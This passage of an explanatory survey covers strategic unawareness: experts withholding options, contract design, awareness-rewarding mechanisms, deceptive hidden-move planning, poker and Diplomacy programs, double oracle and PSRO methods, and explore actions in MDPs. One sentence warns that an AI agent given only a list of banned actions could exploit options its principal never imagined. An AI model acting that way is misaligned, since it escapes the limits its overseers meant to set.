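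So the expert hides the moderate options and reveals the more extreme ones. He can then no longer choose anything between 0.72 and 0.88. But when his ideal lies just above 0.72, settling for 0.72 is only slightly worse for him, while being able to choose 0.88 helps him a good deal whenever he wants a high action. In this example, hiding the moderate options removes about two thirds of what the principal gains from the cap, compared with letting the expert choose freely, and about two thirds of what the expert loses from it.

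The principal doesn't need to know every action to protect herself. When a simple cap would be her best policy if she knew them all, as here, and she already knows the action at which she would set it, the expert reveals every action. If she knows only a nearby action, the expert can hide only the actions closer to the cap than that one. He hides a wider range when he and the principal disagree more.

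The principal would also be protected if she could describe every action and was unsure only which ones were available. She would then permit everything up to a cap, so the expert could not create a gap in her list by keeping quiet.

The wording of the rules matters for a similar reason. If the principal lists what she forbids instead of what she permits, the expert has no reason to reveal anything, because he is free to take any action she has not thought of. A principal who gives an AI agent a list of banned actions takes the same risk.

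Auster and Pavoni also consider a clause that lets the expert propose a new action after he learns the circumstances. If he proposes 0.78, the principal can't wonder why he didn't propose 0.76, because she is unaware of it. She infers only that he prefers 0.78 to everything on her list. She accepts any proposal she would have been willing to list at the start.

For a given level of awareness, this clause benefits the principal on average because it fills the gap in her list. However, an expert who expects to renegotiate may reveal less at the start to push the highest permitted action up further. In the example with β = 0.1, the clause helps the principal only if she starts aware of some action within about 0.12 of the cap.

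The same economists tested the model's predictions in a companion study of about 1,400 Italian retail investors. Investors who knew less about finance reported that advisers offered them fewer products, and they saw those products as more extreme. Both findings fit the model, but they rest on the investors' own reports and could have other explanations. Advisers may offer novices fewer products to avoid confusing them, and novices may see ordinary products as extreme.

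### Contracts about things that nobody can fully describe

Sometimes neither side is aware of the feature that matters, so neither can reveal it. Halpern and Piermont show that the two sides may still be able to write a good contract if they have a name for something they only partly understand. Halpern and Piermont define a concept as a combination of properties, such as particular technical features. Someone is partially aware of a concept if she knows the concept but not all the properties that define it. For example, many people have heard of quantum computers but not of qubits.

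In their example, a buyer wants a computer only if it has property Q. Neither the buyer nor the seller is aware of Q, but both know another property, P, and the term "quantum computer". The buyer is also unsure what the term means, and considers three cases possible:

| Case | Properties of this computer | Is it a "quantum computer"? | Does the buyer want it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P and Q | Yes | Yes |
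| 2 | P only | No | No |
| 3 | Neither | Yes, because the term means something else | No |

The buyer would have to pay in case 3 if the contract required only a quantum computer, and in case 2 if it required only P. Requiring a quantum computer with property P gives the right result in all three cases, although neither party could explain why.

Halpern and Piermont prove a general result about two parties who each own some goods and will each use one item. The result requires that:

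- both parties are aware of the same properties and concepts
- they consider only finitely many cases possible
- each values goods only by the properties and concepts that they are aware of.

There is then a contract that both parties can express and that each likes at least as much as keeping their own goods. It also leaves no way to make one party better off without making the other worse off. If each party also knows what the other is aware of, both can be sure of this in advance. If they care only about properties, they don't need concepts.

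The result fails if the parties are aware of different things. Suppose Ann and Bob each own one item. Ann wants to keep hers only if it has property P, which Bob is unaware of. Bob wants to keep his only if it has property Q, which Ann is unaware of. They should swap if and only if neither item has its property. The contract therefore has to mention both P and Q, so neither of them can write it alone.

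Halpern and Piermont consider it reasonable to assume that the parties are equally aware, because people who have read a contract are aware of everything it mentions. This justifies the assumption once a draft exists. But someone has to put each clause into the draft, and Halpern and Piermont acknowledge that a party may prefer to leave one out so that the other side never thinks of the issue. The theorem shows that a good contract exists, but not that the parties will arrive at it.

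### Paying agents to make others aware

One remedy is to reward people for raising new possibilities. In Piermont's *Iterated Revelation* (2023), a decision maker deals with a single expert over several rounds. In each round, the expert chooses whether to reveal something new, and the decision maker then proposes a new contract that the expert can accept or reject. In *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025), Pram and Schipper write that this procedure can lead to efficient outcomes, and they extend the idea to groups.

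Pram and Schipper study mechanisms, which are rules that turn people's reports into a decision and a set of payments. They point out that ordinary mechanisms reward people for information, which is different from awareness. For example, a builder might say that digging near a railway station may or may not turn up an unexploded wartime bomb. This is necessarily true, so it carries no information in the usual sense, but a client who had never thought of bombs will now want to ask every bidder what finding one would cost.

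A bidder in an auction may gain by keeping quiet about something another bidder is unaware of. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and bidders do best to bid what the item is worth to them. Suppose it is worth 2 to Ann. Bob thinks it is worth 1 to him, but it would be worth 3 if he were aware of something that Ann knows. If Ann keeps quiet, she wins, pays 1 and gains 1. If she tells Bob, he bids 3 and wins, and she gains nothing. So she keeps quiet and gets the item, even though it would be worth more to Bob.

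Pram and Schipper's mechanism replaces the single bid with a series of reports:

1. Each agent describes their own costs or values, factor by factor. A mediator then tells everyone about all the factors that anyone has mentioned.
2. Each agent adds the factors that were missing from their description, without changing what they have already reported.
3. When nobody has anything to add, the mediator chooses the outcome with the highest total value.

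If everyone reports truthfully, the process takes at most three rounds. In one example, a supplier lists two items that cost 23 and 41, for a total of 64. A rival lists two items that cost 38 and 29, for a total of 67. The totals are not comparable because only one item appears on both lists. After the mediator combines the lists, the first supplier adds 16 for the item it missed and gets the job at a total cost of 80.

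The payments have two parts. In the version that Pram and Schipper develop furthest, each agent pays for any loss that their participation causes the others, as the winner of a second-price auction does. This makes honest reporting each agent's best strategy at any given level of awareness. The second part rewards an agent for raising awareness if they are the first to report every factor on the final combined list and no other agent does so at the same point. The reward is large enough to cover the most that the agent could have gained by pretending to be less aware, and the other agents share its cost equally.

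The reward works because agents can hide a factor they know about but can't report one they have never thought of. The mechanism therefore only has to make revealing a factor at least as profitable as hiding it.

In the auction, Ann tells Bob what she knows for a reward of 1. Bob wins an item worth 3 to him, but he gains nothing overall because he pays 2 for it and gives Ann her reward. Ann gains 1, the same as if she had kept quiet. The item goes to the person who values it most, and the benefit goes to the auctioneer, who receives 2 instead of 1.

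The mechanism can leave a participant worse off than if she had stayed out. Suppose Ann values an item at 1 and believes Bob values it at 3, so she expects to lose the auction and pay nothing. Bob then raises a factor she was unaware of, which makes the item worth 2 to her and 1 to him. Ann wins the item and pays 1 for it, but she also owes Bob a reward of 2, so she has a net loss of 1. She had no way to foresee this. An agent who is aware of her own unawareness might fear such a loss and refuse to join.

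Pram and Schipper prove that this version of the mechanism never pays out more than it takes in, so unforeseen problems can't justify a deficit. But it may take in more than it pays out. It also can only combine what the participants already know, so a factor that none of them has thought of stays missing.

Agents might also bring up irrelevant factors to collect larger rewards. This would not change the decision, and Pram and Schipper offer a modified version that excludes such factors from the payment calculation. They also assume that agents who hear of a new factor know at once how it affects them, whereas a real supplier might need weeks to estimate the cost.

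In a version for procurement, no supplier can lose by taking part, because the buyer pays the lowest bidder the second-lowest bid and also pays any reward for raising awareness. Even a supplier who suspects that rivals know more therefore has no reason to stay away. In 2024, three US agencies, including NASA and the Department of Defense, proposed to prohibit auctions of this kind, in which suppliers bid the price down, for complex design and construction services. Critics say that auctions keep buyers and sellers from using each other's expertise when they design a project, and the rounds of reports are meant to address this objection.

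### Planning with a move the opponent does not know

In a contest, a player who knows of a hidden move may prefer not to sell that knowledge and instead wait for the right moment to use it. Several planning programs use hypergames to do this. Trencsenyi and colleagues note that hypergame theorists call the resulting unexpected outcome a "strategic surprise". An opponent who sees the move becomes aware of it, so the planner has to decide when revealing it is worthwhile.

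Kulkarni and Fu (2021), in *Synthesis of Deceptive Strategies in Reachability Games with Action Misperception*, study games in which one player tries to reach a goal and the other tries to prevent it. The players take turns and see everything that happens. Their planner tracks both the position and the moves that the opponent currently believes the planner has. Using a hidden move can change both. The opponent may also infer moves he hasn't seen. For example, someone who watches a rival jump five stairs will assume that she can also jump three or four.

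A planner with a hidden move can lose her advantage by using it too early, as a game with four positions shows. The opponent repeatedly chooses between two paths. One leads to a position from which the planner can reach the goal with her hidden move. The other leads to a position from which she can only send the game back to the opponent's choice. She can't reach the goal without the hidden move, and he doesn't know about it, so he thinks both paths are safe. She wins if she waits to use it until he takes the dangerous path. If she uses it earlier, on the other path, he learns of it and avoids the dangerous path from then on.

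Kulkarni and Fu prove that hiding moves gives no advantage if the planner must be certain to win within a finite number of steps. A path that is really safe for the opponent also looks safe to him, so he might take it every time. Hiding moves can help if the planner needs only to win with probability one and can wait as long as necessary. This assumes that the opponent chooses at random, with some chance of taking each path that looks safe, so he eventually takes one that is actually dangerous.

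One test of the planner used a game of capture the flag on a five-by-five grid, where the planner could jump over walls and cut through fences. When both players knew all the available actions, the planner could force a win from 6,133 of the 6,388 possible situations. When the opponent started out unaware of both abilities, the planner could win with probability one from 237 of the remaining 255, or 93%. When the planner had to take the flags in a fixed order without colliding with the opponent, the corresponding figure was 144 of 156, or 92%.

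These percentages cover only situations the planner would otherwise have lost, which were at most about 4% of the total. They also depend heavily on how the opponent behaves. An opponent who kept to one safe path out of habit would never fall into the trap, and one who suspected the planner had hidden moves might be more careful. The planner also has to know exactly what the opponent is unaware of and how he will revise his beliefs when he sees something new.

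Shi and Han (2023), in *Quantitative Planning with Action Deception in Concurrent Stochastic Games*, address a harder case, in which both players move at once, chance affects the result, and each player tries to reach their own goal first. They measure the value of a hidden move as the extra payoff it brings compared with playing against a fully informed opponent. Their planner starts from the equilibrium of the game as the opponent perceives it, and works out when to deviate by using the hidden move. Until then, it can influence the opponent's beliefs to induce choices that benefit the planner. Shi and Han prove that their method maximises a lower bound on the value of the hidden move, and demonstrate it on a soccer-inspired robot planning problem.

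Using a hidden move does not always reveal it to the opponent. Kulkarni and Fu suggest that if chance affects how the players move, and the opponent sees only the positions they reach, he may attribute the hidden move's effect to a move he already knows. The planner could then use the hidden move more than once.

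## How do game-playing programs plan with only some of the moves?

The planners just described exploit an opponent who doesn't know that a certain move exists. A game-playing program can be vulnerable in the same way, even though its designers know all the rules. When a game has too many moves for any program to compare, the program plans with a small selection of them, both for itself and for its opponents. Researchers have measured how much this weakens programs' play in poker and the board game Diplomacy, and have found ways to bring a missing move back into a program's plans.

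### Poker with a few bet sizes

In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, each player holds private cards and bets over up to four rounds. A player who faces a bet can fold and give up the pot (the chips bet so far), call by matching the bet, or raise. "No-limit" means a bet can be any number of chips up to all the player has left. The game tree has about 10¹⁶⁵ positions, compared with about 10¹⁷ when the rules fix the bet sizes (Ganzfried, 2015, *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*).

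Poker programs shrink the game by keeping only a few bet sizes, such as half the pot, the full pot and all-in (every remaining chip), which is called action abstraction. They also group similar cards together. The program then computes an approximate equilibrium of the smaller game, often over months on a supercomputer, and uses it as a "blueprint" for real play. Brown and Sandholm pointed out in *Simultaneous Abstraction and Equilibrium Finding in Games* (2015) that a designer has to leave bets out before solving the game, but can't tell which bets matter until it is solved.

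An opponent can still bet any amount. If the program planned for bets of 100 and 200 chips and the opponent bets 150, the blueprint has no reply. For years the standard answer was action translation, which treats the bet as one of the sizes the program knows. The simplest version picks the nearest size. Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron (2009), in *Probabilistic state translation in extensive games with large action sets*, showed that this can make a program very exploitable, meaning an opponent who knows its strategy can win a lot from it. For example, an opponent with a strong hand can bet just below the point where the program starts rounding up, and the program will call as readily as it would call a smaller bet. Schnizlein and his colleagues proposed choosing at random between the neighbouring sizes, with probabilities that depend on how close the real bet is to each.

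Ganzfried and Sandholm, in *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces*, introduced a better formula for those probabilities in 2013, the pseudo-harmonic mapping. Let *x* be the real bet and let *A* and *B* be the nearest smaller and larger sizes in the abstraction, all measured in pots. The program reads the bet as *A* with probability

(*B* − *x*)(1 + *A*) / [(*B* − *A*)(1 + *x*)]

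and as *B* otherwise. Suppose the abstraction has half-pot and full-pot bets and the opponent bets three quarters of the pot. The top of the fraction is 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 and the bottom is 0.5 × 1.75 = 0.875, so the program reads the bet as half-pot with probability 3/7 and as full-pot with probability 4/7.

The odds are uneven even though the bet lies exactly halfway between the two sizes. The formula comes from exact solutions of simplified poker games, one of which shows why. Suppose the bettor holds either a certain winner or a certain loser, and the other player can't tell which. A bluff of *x* pots wins one pot if the other player folds and loses *x* pots if he calls. Bluffing therefore gains nothing on average if he calls with probability 1/(1 + *x*), which is 2/3 for a half-pot bet, 1/2 for a full-pot bet and 4/7 for a three-quarter-pot bet. A program that has replies only to the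 half-pot and full-pot bets, and mixes them by the formula, calls a three-quarter-pot bet with probability 3/7 × 2/3 + 4/7 × 1/2, which is also exactly 4/7.

Real poker is less tidy. Claudico, a program that used this formula, played 80,000 hands against four of the best human specialists in 2015 and lost by about 9 big blinds per 100 hands. (The big blind is a forced opening bet, here 100 chips, and each player started every hand with 20,000.) Ganzfried, who helped build Claudico, describes two hands that went wrong because of translation:

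- Claudico folded an ace and a four after putting in about half its chips. It needed to win only about a quarter of the time for a call to pay, and would have won about a third of the time against the hand its opponent held. But it had translated a raise downwards, so it was following a strategy for a pot in which it had invested about 7,000 chips, when the true figure was close to 10,000.
- In the other hand, a human raised by slightly less than the smallest raise in the abstraction. The formula gave a chance of only about 3% that Claudico would read this as a call, but that is what happened. Claudico later folded a good hand with about three quarters of its chips in the pot.

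Both folds would have been reasonable if the pot had been the size Claudico assumed. A single misreading distorts every later decision in the hand, and strong players can provoke such misreadings on purpose. Ganzfried argues that neither a better formula nor a better choice of bet sizes would remove the problem, because any abstraction small enough to solve leaves some sizes out. Some programs from the University of Alberta tried to correct the error by making an extra bet so that the real pot matched the assumed one, but it was a bet they would otherwise have avoided.

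### When a longer list of moves makes a worse player

More computing power lets a designer add bet sizes, but Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) found in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* that adding them can make a program play worse. They used Leduc hold'em, a poker game small enough to solve exactly, with six cards and two betting rounds. In their no-limit version, each player had 12 chips and could choose among 12 bet sizes, from a quarter of the pot to all-in.

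They solved the game with various bets left out and computed each strategy's exploitability in the full game. Exploitability is how much more a strategy loses to its best counter-strategy than an equilibrium strategy would. These are some of the results for the first player, in thousandths of a chip per hand:

| Bets the program has in its plans | Bets it expects from the opponent | Exploitability |
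|---|---|---|
| All-in | All-in | 238.0 |
| Pot, all-in | All-in | 246.2 |
| Pot, all-in | Pot, all-in | 373.3 |
| Half-pot, pot, double pot, all-in | The same four | 94.0 |
| All 12 | All-in | 247.7 |
| All-in | All 12 | 5.7 |
| Pot, all-in | All 12 | 2.8 |

Adding a pot-sized bet for both players raised exploitability from 238.0 to 373.3, but with four bet sizes each it fell to 94.0. A finer abstraction can therefore help, though the first added sizes may increase exploitability.

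In this game, leaving out the opponent's options was much more harmful to a program than leaving out its own. A program that could use all 12 bets but expected only all-in bets from its opponent was highly exploitable (the row with 247.7), while one that could bet only all-in but had planned for everything the opponent might do was almost unexploitable (the row with 5.7).

A small table game explains why extra options can hurt. The numbers are what the row player wins and the column player loses.

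| | Column plays a | Column plays b | Column plays c | Column plays d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Row plays B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose Row considers only B for herself and only c for Column. She plays B and gets at least 5, even if Column actually has all four replies. If she also considers A, she switches to it because it earns 8 against c. Column then plays d, which she hadn't considered, and she gets 0. Adding A led her to try to exploit a weakness that Column doesn't have.

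Adding another of the opponent's options to the model can hurt too. If Row expects only a and b, she can secure 7 in her model by playing B at least 5/8 of the time. One such strategy is the equilibrium strategy of the full game, which plays B 8/9 of the time and guarantees about 5.3 in that game. If she also considers c, her model's only solution is to play B 6/11 of the time. Column can then hold her to about 3.3 by playing d, which her model still omits.

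Waugh and colleagues prove that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, giving the program extra options never increases its exploitability if the plan already includes everything the opponent can do. In a large game, though, a plan usually can't include all of the opponent's options. They also acknowledge evidence that larger abstract games can help, since the program that solved the largest one had, roughly speaking, won each year's computer poker competition.

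An abstract game can have several equilibria of different quality, and Waugh and colleagues computed only one for each set of bets. Which equilibrium they happened to find might explain some of the pattern. However, when they grouped cards instead of bets, they also found the best equilibrium of each abstract game, and some finer abstractions still did worse than coarser ones. Ganzfried and Sandholm later reported a related paradox, that a program can improve when its designer leaves out optimal actions and includes suboptimal ones.

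### Solving for the bet the opponent really made

A program can avoid translation by computing a reply to the actual bet during the hand. Libratus, the first program to beat top humans at two-player no-limit hold'em, did this in 2017. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) explains the method and the difficulty it had to overcome.

Planning only the rest of a hand is difficult when information is hidden, because the best play can depend on what came before. Suppose a coin lands heads or tails and only Ann sees it. She can sell the coin, which earns her 0.50 dollars if it is heads and costs her 0.50 if it is tails. Or she can let Bob guess how it landed, winning a dollar if he is wrong and losing a dollar if he is right. Bob does best to guess tails three quarters of the time, because Ann would often have sold a coin that landed heads.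 If the selling prices were swapped, he should guess heads three quarters of the time. Bob's part of the game is the same in both cases, but his best strategy depends on the value of an option Ann turned down.

When the opponent makes a bet that the abstraction lacks, the program therefore takes these steps:

1. It builds a subgame that starts with the real bet and covers the rest of the hand. Later bets in the subgame can again come from a short list.
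2. For each hand the opponent might hold, it estimates from the blueprint how much he could have won by using only the bets in the abstraction.
3. It solves a version of the subgame in which the opponent may take that amount instead of playing on. This pushes the solution towards a reply that leaves him no better off for having made the unusual bet.
4. It adds the bet and the reply to its blueprint, and repeats the process if the opponent surprises it again.

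Brown and Sandholm tested this on a smaller version of hold'em. One player could bet half, three quarters or all of the pot, and the other had planned without the three-quarter bet. When the second player translated that bet with the pseudo-harmonic formula, its exploitability was 1.465 big blinds per hand. With subgame solving, its exploitability was between 0.119 and 0.150, depending on the variant, so the best variant reduced it by more than 90%.

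In January 2017, Libratus beat four top specialists by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 120,000 hands. Claudico had lost by about 92 in the same units. Subgame solving doesn't explain the whole difference, because Libratus also computed its blueprint with an improved algorithm and used the new method only from the third betting round onwards. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) offered a way to stop the calculation before the end of the hand. This made it practical to solve subgames from the first bets, so a program no longer had to translate bets at all. Other researchers tried to improve the list of bets itself. In *RL-CFR*, Li, Fang and Huang (2024) replaced the fixed list with one that a learning program adapts to the situation.

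All this depends on the program knowing the rules. Its plans may leave out a bet of 150 chips, but once someone makes that bet, the program can calculate exactly what may follow. A player who has only a virtual move as a placeholder cannot do this.

### Choosing among 10²⁰ actions in Diplomacy

Every missing bet size has a neighbour on the scale of bets, but actions in the game Diplomacy have no such scale. Seven players fight for control of Europe, and on each turn they all write down an order for every unit they have. A unit can hold its position, move, support another unit, or take part in transport across water. One action is a set of orders for all of a player's units. A player may have up to 17 units with an average of 26 valid orders each, so a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions in one turn. The programs described here play "no-press" Diplomacy, in which the players can't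 talk to each other.

*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes SearchBot, a program that first learned to imitate people from about 46,000 online games. The imitation policy estimates how likely a person would be to choose each action. On every turn, SearchBot keeps only the most likely actions for each player, including itself. It usually keeps five per unit, so a player with ten units gets 50 candidates. It then looks a few turns ahead to estimate the outcomes of combinations of candidates, approximates an equilibrium among them, and chooses its own action from that equilibrium.

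SearchBot considered only some of the possible moves and still reached the top 2% of players on a popular Diplomacy website. It averaged 26.6% of the available score, compared with 14.3% for an average player in a seven-player game. Even a version with only two candidate moves per player did much better than the imitation policy alone.

SearchBot's performance also depended on considering several options for the other players. Gray and colleagues compared it with a program that searched only its own candidates and assumed that everyone else would follow the imitation policy. Against six copies of that policy, the simpler program scored 69.3% to SearchBot's 52.7%, because its assumption was correct. SearchBot did better when the two programs played each other. One SearchBot scored 17.2% against six copies of the simpler program, while one copy of the simpler program scored 11.1% against six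 SearchBots.

SearchBot cannot find a good action, however long it searches, if its imitation policy rates that action as too unlikely to be a candidate. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2021) shows a position in which France looks strong, but exactly two of Austria's possible actions would drive out a key French unit. A random draw would pick one of them about once in a million tries. A program that overlooks them misjudges the position whichever side it plays.

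### Adding moves until nobody wants another

A method called double oracle starts with a few moves and adds others as needed. McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced it in 2003, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, for problems such as planning a robot's path when an adversary chooses where to place sensors. The "oracles" are procedures, one for each player, that find the best reply to a given opponent strategy from the full set of moves. Finding a best reply is much easier than finding an equilibrium.

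Rock-paper-scissors shows how it works when both players start with rock alone:

| Round | Moves in the small game | Its equilibrium | Best reply from the full game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Both play rock | Paper, which wins every time |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Both play paper | Scissors, which wins every time |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | Each move a third of the time | None does better than a tie on average |

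After each round, both players add the best reply to their lists. In round 3 no reply improves on what they already have, so the process stops.

When the double oracle algorithm stops, the result is an equilibrium of the full game, because the oracles have checked every move and found none that would help either player. If there are finitely many moves, the algorithm must eventually stop, since each round adds at least one. Adam, Horčík and colleagues (2020) proved in *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* that the algorithm also converges to an equilibrium in a broad class of two-player games of pure conflict with infinitely many moves.

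Unlike rock-paper-scissors, some games can be solved without considering every move. One example is the table game of Waugh and colleagues, starting with only B for Row and c for Column. Row's best reply to c is A, so she adds it and switches to it. Column's best reply to A is d, so he adds that. In the equilibrium of the resulting two-by-two game, Row plays B 8/9 of the time and gets about 5.3. Columns a and b would both give her more, so Column has no reason to add them, and the process stops at an equilibrium of the full game. Stopping earlier is risky. After one step Row plays A, and an opponent free to use any column can hold her to 0, whereas B guaranteed her 5.

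Bakhtin and colleagues adapted double oracle for a Diplomacy program called DORA, which learned entirely by playing against itself. One neural network proposes candidate actions and another estimates the value of positions. On each turn in training, DORA approximates an equilibrium among the candidates and then looks for a better reply for each player. It can't check 10²⁰ actions, so it creates variations of actions that the equilibrium often uses. For each variation, it picks a random place on the map and gives new orders to the player's units around it. If the best variation improves enough on the equilibrium, it becomes a candidate and DORA computes the equilibrium again. The proposal network learns from the final equilibrium, so it can propose the useful variations itself in later games.

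Bakhtin and colleagues measured the effect in a two-player version of the game, France against Austria. They trained the program in three ways and compared its strength on the Elo scale, which chess players also use:

| How the program found new actions in training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| It used only its own proposals | 927 |
| It also tried random legal actions | 956 |
| It also tried local changes to good actions | 1,023 |

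Each rating has a standard error of 13 points, and a lead of 96 points corresponds to an expected score of about 63%. Random actions helped little because almost all actions in so large a set are useless. The final version of DORA beat top human players of this variant, with an average score of 78% after an adjustment for luck. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) confirms that DORA needs this kind of exploration to perform well when it starts from scratch.

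DORA still overlooked good actions. Bakhtin and colleagues trained an opponent to beat it, and that opponent won 90.5% of its games. That fell to 85.8% when DORA also searched for new candidate actions during play, so the search was finding actions that the trained network had missed.

In the seven-player game, one DORA scored 11.0% against six SearchBots, which is below an equal share, while one SearchBot scored 1.1% against six DORAs. A DORA also did badly against six from a separate training run, scoring between 3% and 8%. This is probably because players in Diplomacy have to coordinate. An order to support another unit works only if it exactly matches what that unit does, and DORAs from different training runs had learned different conventions. The strongest program against human-like players in these tests, which scored 36.3% against six SearchBots, started from human games and kept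 its human-like proposals fixed during training. To play well with such players, a program needs a list of candidate moves that includes what its partners will actually do, which isn't always what an ideal player would do.

### From single moves to whole strategies

In a long game, a best reply is a complete strategy, which machine-learning researchers call a policy. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extended double oracle to policies in a method called policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. The program keeps a collection of policies, starting with one that moves at random. It plays them against each other to fill in a table of average results and computes an equilibrium of that table, which is a mixture of policies. It then trains a new policy to beat opponents drawn from that mixture, adds it to the collection, and repeats the process. The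 training usually uses reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves by trial and error.

If training always found a true best reply, PSRO would have the same guarantee as double oracle. If it found replies within some known margin of the best, no player could gain more than that margin by deviating once PSRO stopped. With a neural network, the margin is usually unknown. If training finds no improvement, there may be none, or training may have missed it. In rock-paper-scissors, if the oracle never tried scissors, PSRO would stop in round 2 and return "always play paper" for both players. Bob made the same mistake in the hypergame example because he had never heard of scissors.

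The 2017 paper notes that even perfect replies can become too specialised for one equilibrium when there are more than two players or when the players' interests partly coincide. In two-player games of pure conflict, such replies may still handle situations badly if no equilibrium strategy leads to them.

In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to use language models as the oracle. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game and either the code of the opposing policies or a summary of them, and prompted it to write a program that would beat the current mixture. LLM-PSRO, an earlier system from 2025, sampled several programs and kept the best. Hennes and colleagues added feedback, so the model could revise a program based on how it performed. Because each policy is commented code, a person can read what a new strategy does, which is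 hardly possible with a neural network.

One test used 1,000-round matches of rock-paper-scissors, where a player can profit by spotting patterns in the opponent's moves. Hennes and colleagues let each method add policies for 20 iterations, then played the resulting mixture against 43 hand-written programs from past competitions. The table compares their methods with others, in points per match. Playing at random would score about 0 on average.

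| Method | Average result against the 43 programs | Average loss to the most dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| Language model writes each policy once | 130.2 | 66.7 |
| Language model revises losing policies, up to ten times | 159.8 | 37.7 |
| Language model with large-scale evolutionary search | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| PSRO with a neural network | −108.9 | 423.2 |
| An older learning method without a language model (2023) | 164.8 | 16.3 |

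All the language-model versions did far better than PSRO with a neural network, which did worse than random play. PSRO is sound in theory, but weak replies spoiled it here. But the older learning method beat all three language-model versions on both measures. The evolutionary search scored lower on average, which Hennes and colleagues attribute to what it optimises. It looks for good replies to the current equilibrium mixture, where weak opponents carry little weight, so learning to exploit them brings little benefit. Its apparent advantage in the last column is uncertain because its results varied widely between runs.

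A language model starts with knowledge of strategies that a neural network would have to discover over millions of games. Using one does not restore the guarantee, since a better program may exist even if the model fails to write it. The last column of the table is similarly limited because it covers only 43 known opponents, and a new one might do more damage.

*The Hidden Game Problem* (2025) presents its learning method as a variant of double oracle. The method aims to keep "swap regret" low, which measures how much a player could have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. When all players have low swap regret, their play approaches a correlated equilibrium, a looser kind of equilibrium in which the players' choices can depend on one another. For games with more than two players, this goal is more suitable than the usual guarantee, which is meant for games of pure conflict.

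## How can an agent find options it does not know about?

Game-playing programs can search for a missing move because they have the rules, which define every legal move. An agent without such rules has to decide whether to search, and it has no reason to search unless it suspects that an option is missing.

### Can an agent have reason to suspect a gap?

Grant and Quiggin prove that, in the standard logic of belief, a player can never believe that there is something she is unaware of. In their model, a player believes a statement if it is true in every course of play she considers possible. She can test the statement "I am aware of everything" only against possibilities she can name, and she is aware of all of those. So she believes it, although it is false in the full game.

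The result depends on how a model represents unawareness. It fails in an older approach that counts a player as unaware of a statement when she knows an equivalent one but has not made the connection. Halpern and Rêgo's virtual moves also let a player suspect that there are moves she is unaware of, but they do not explain where the suspicion comes from.

Grant and Quiggin use induction to explain how a player can come to believe that she is unaware of something. They count a statement as supported by a player's history if she believes that it was true at some point in the past and does not believe that it was ever false. If her awareness has grown, her history supports the statement "There is something I am unaware of." She also has grounds to think that she has missed something if she sees that her opponent in a two-player game has.

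Both tests are easy to pass, since one past surprise or one less aware opponent is enough. A player can never establish that she was missing nothing, so the argument gives her reason to suspect undiscovered options even when there are none. Grant and Quiggin accept that such reasoning could be paralysing if taken to an extreme, so they add a "small world principle", by which a player treats her picture of the game as complete once the rest of it is simple enough. For example, if she has noticed that unforeseen possibilities always came to her attention at least five moves before they mattered, she can plan as though she knew everything once five or fewer moves remain.

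Suspicion can also change a decision without leading to discovery. In one example, an owner can sell a firm for 1, its value if nothing happens. A business opportunity would raise the value and a lawsuit would lower it. The buyer is aware only of the opportunity and the owner only of the lawsuit, so each thinks a sale can only help them, and they trade. Grant and Quiggin suggest a cautious rule of refusing a deal if something that only the other party knows could turn it into a loss. If either party follows the rule, there is no sale. But the sale only moves value from one party to the other, so on average refusing it protects one of them and costs the other the same amount. Neither can tell which of them it protects without seeing the full game.

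### The explore action

Once an agent suspects that it is missing some options, it has to decide how long to search for them. The standard model of an agent that makes a series of decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) extends this model to an agent that knows some of the actions and realises that there may be others.

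This agent has an "explore" action, which leaves the state unchanged but may reveal a new action. Exploring could mean thinking about a chess position or trying random movements of a robot. It usually has a downside, such as lost time. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020), which reviews the model for use with robots, adds that after discovering a useful action, a robot can perform it safely.

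The discovery probability D(*j*, *t*) is the chance that an agent finds a new action on its next try if *j* actions are still hidden in the current state and it has already failed *t* − 1 times. It can change with *t* in different ways:

- It rises for someone looking for the power button on a new phone, because each failure rules out one place.
- It falls for someone looking for a proof, who comes to doubt that there is one.
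- It stays constant if the agent tests possibilities at random from a fixed set.

Suppose one action is left to find. The chance that the agent misses it in *T* tries is the product of the chances of failing on each try. The table shows the chance of missing it for three discovery probabilities.

| Number of tries | D = 0.01 | D = 1/(*t* + 1) | D = 1/(*t* + 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9% | 54.5% |
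| 100 | 37% | 1% | 50.5% |
| 300 | 5% | 0.3% | 50.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.1% | 50.05% |

In the second case the product is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on, which cancels to 1/(*T* + 1). In the third it is (*T* + 2)/(2(*T* + 1)), which never falls below one half. An agent in the third case has a 25% chance of success on its first try, compared with 1% in the first case, but even with unlimited tries it has only a 50% chance of ever finding the action.

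### When can an agent learn to play well?

Halpern and colleagues prove that the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + … decides whether the search can succeed. They say that an agent can learn to play near-optimally if its average reward eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best it could get with all the actions, with a probability as close to 1 as desired. If no single try is certain to succeed and the sum is finite, no algorithm can guarantee this. If the sum is infinite, an algorithm exists. (In a problem with only one state, the impossibility result uses D(*j*, *t*) for the number of actions that are really missing.)

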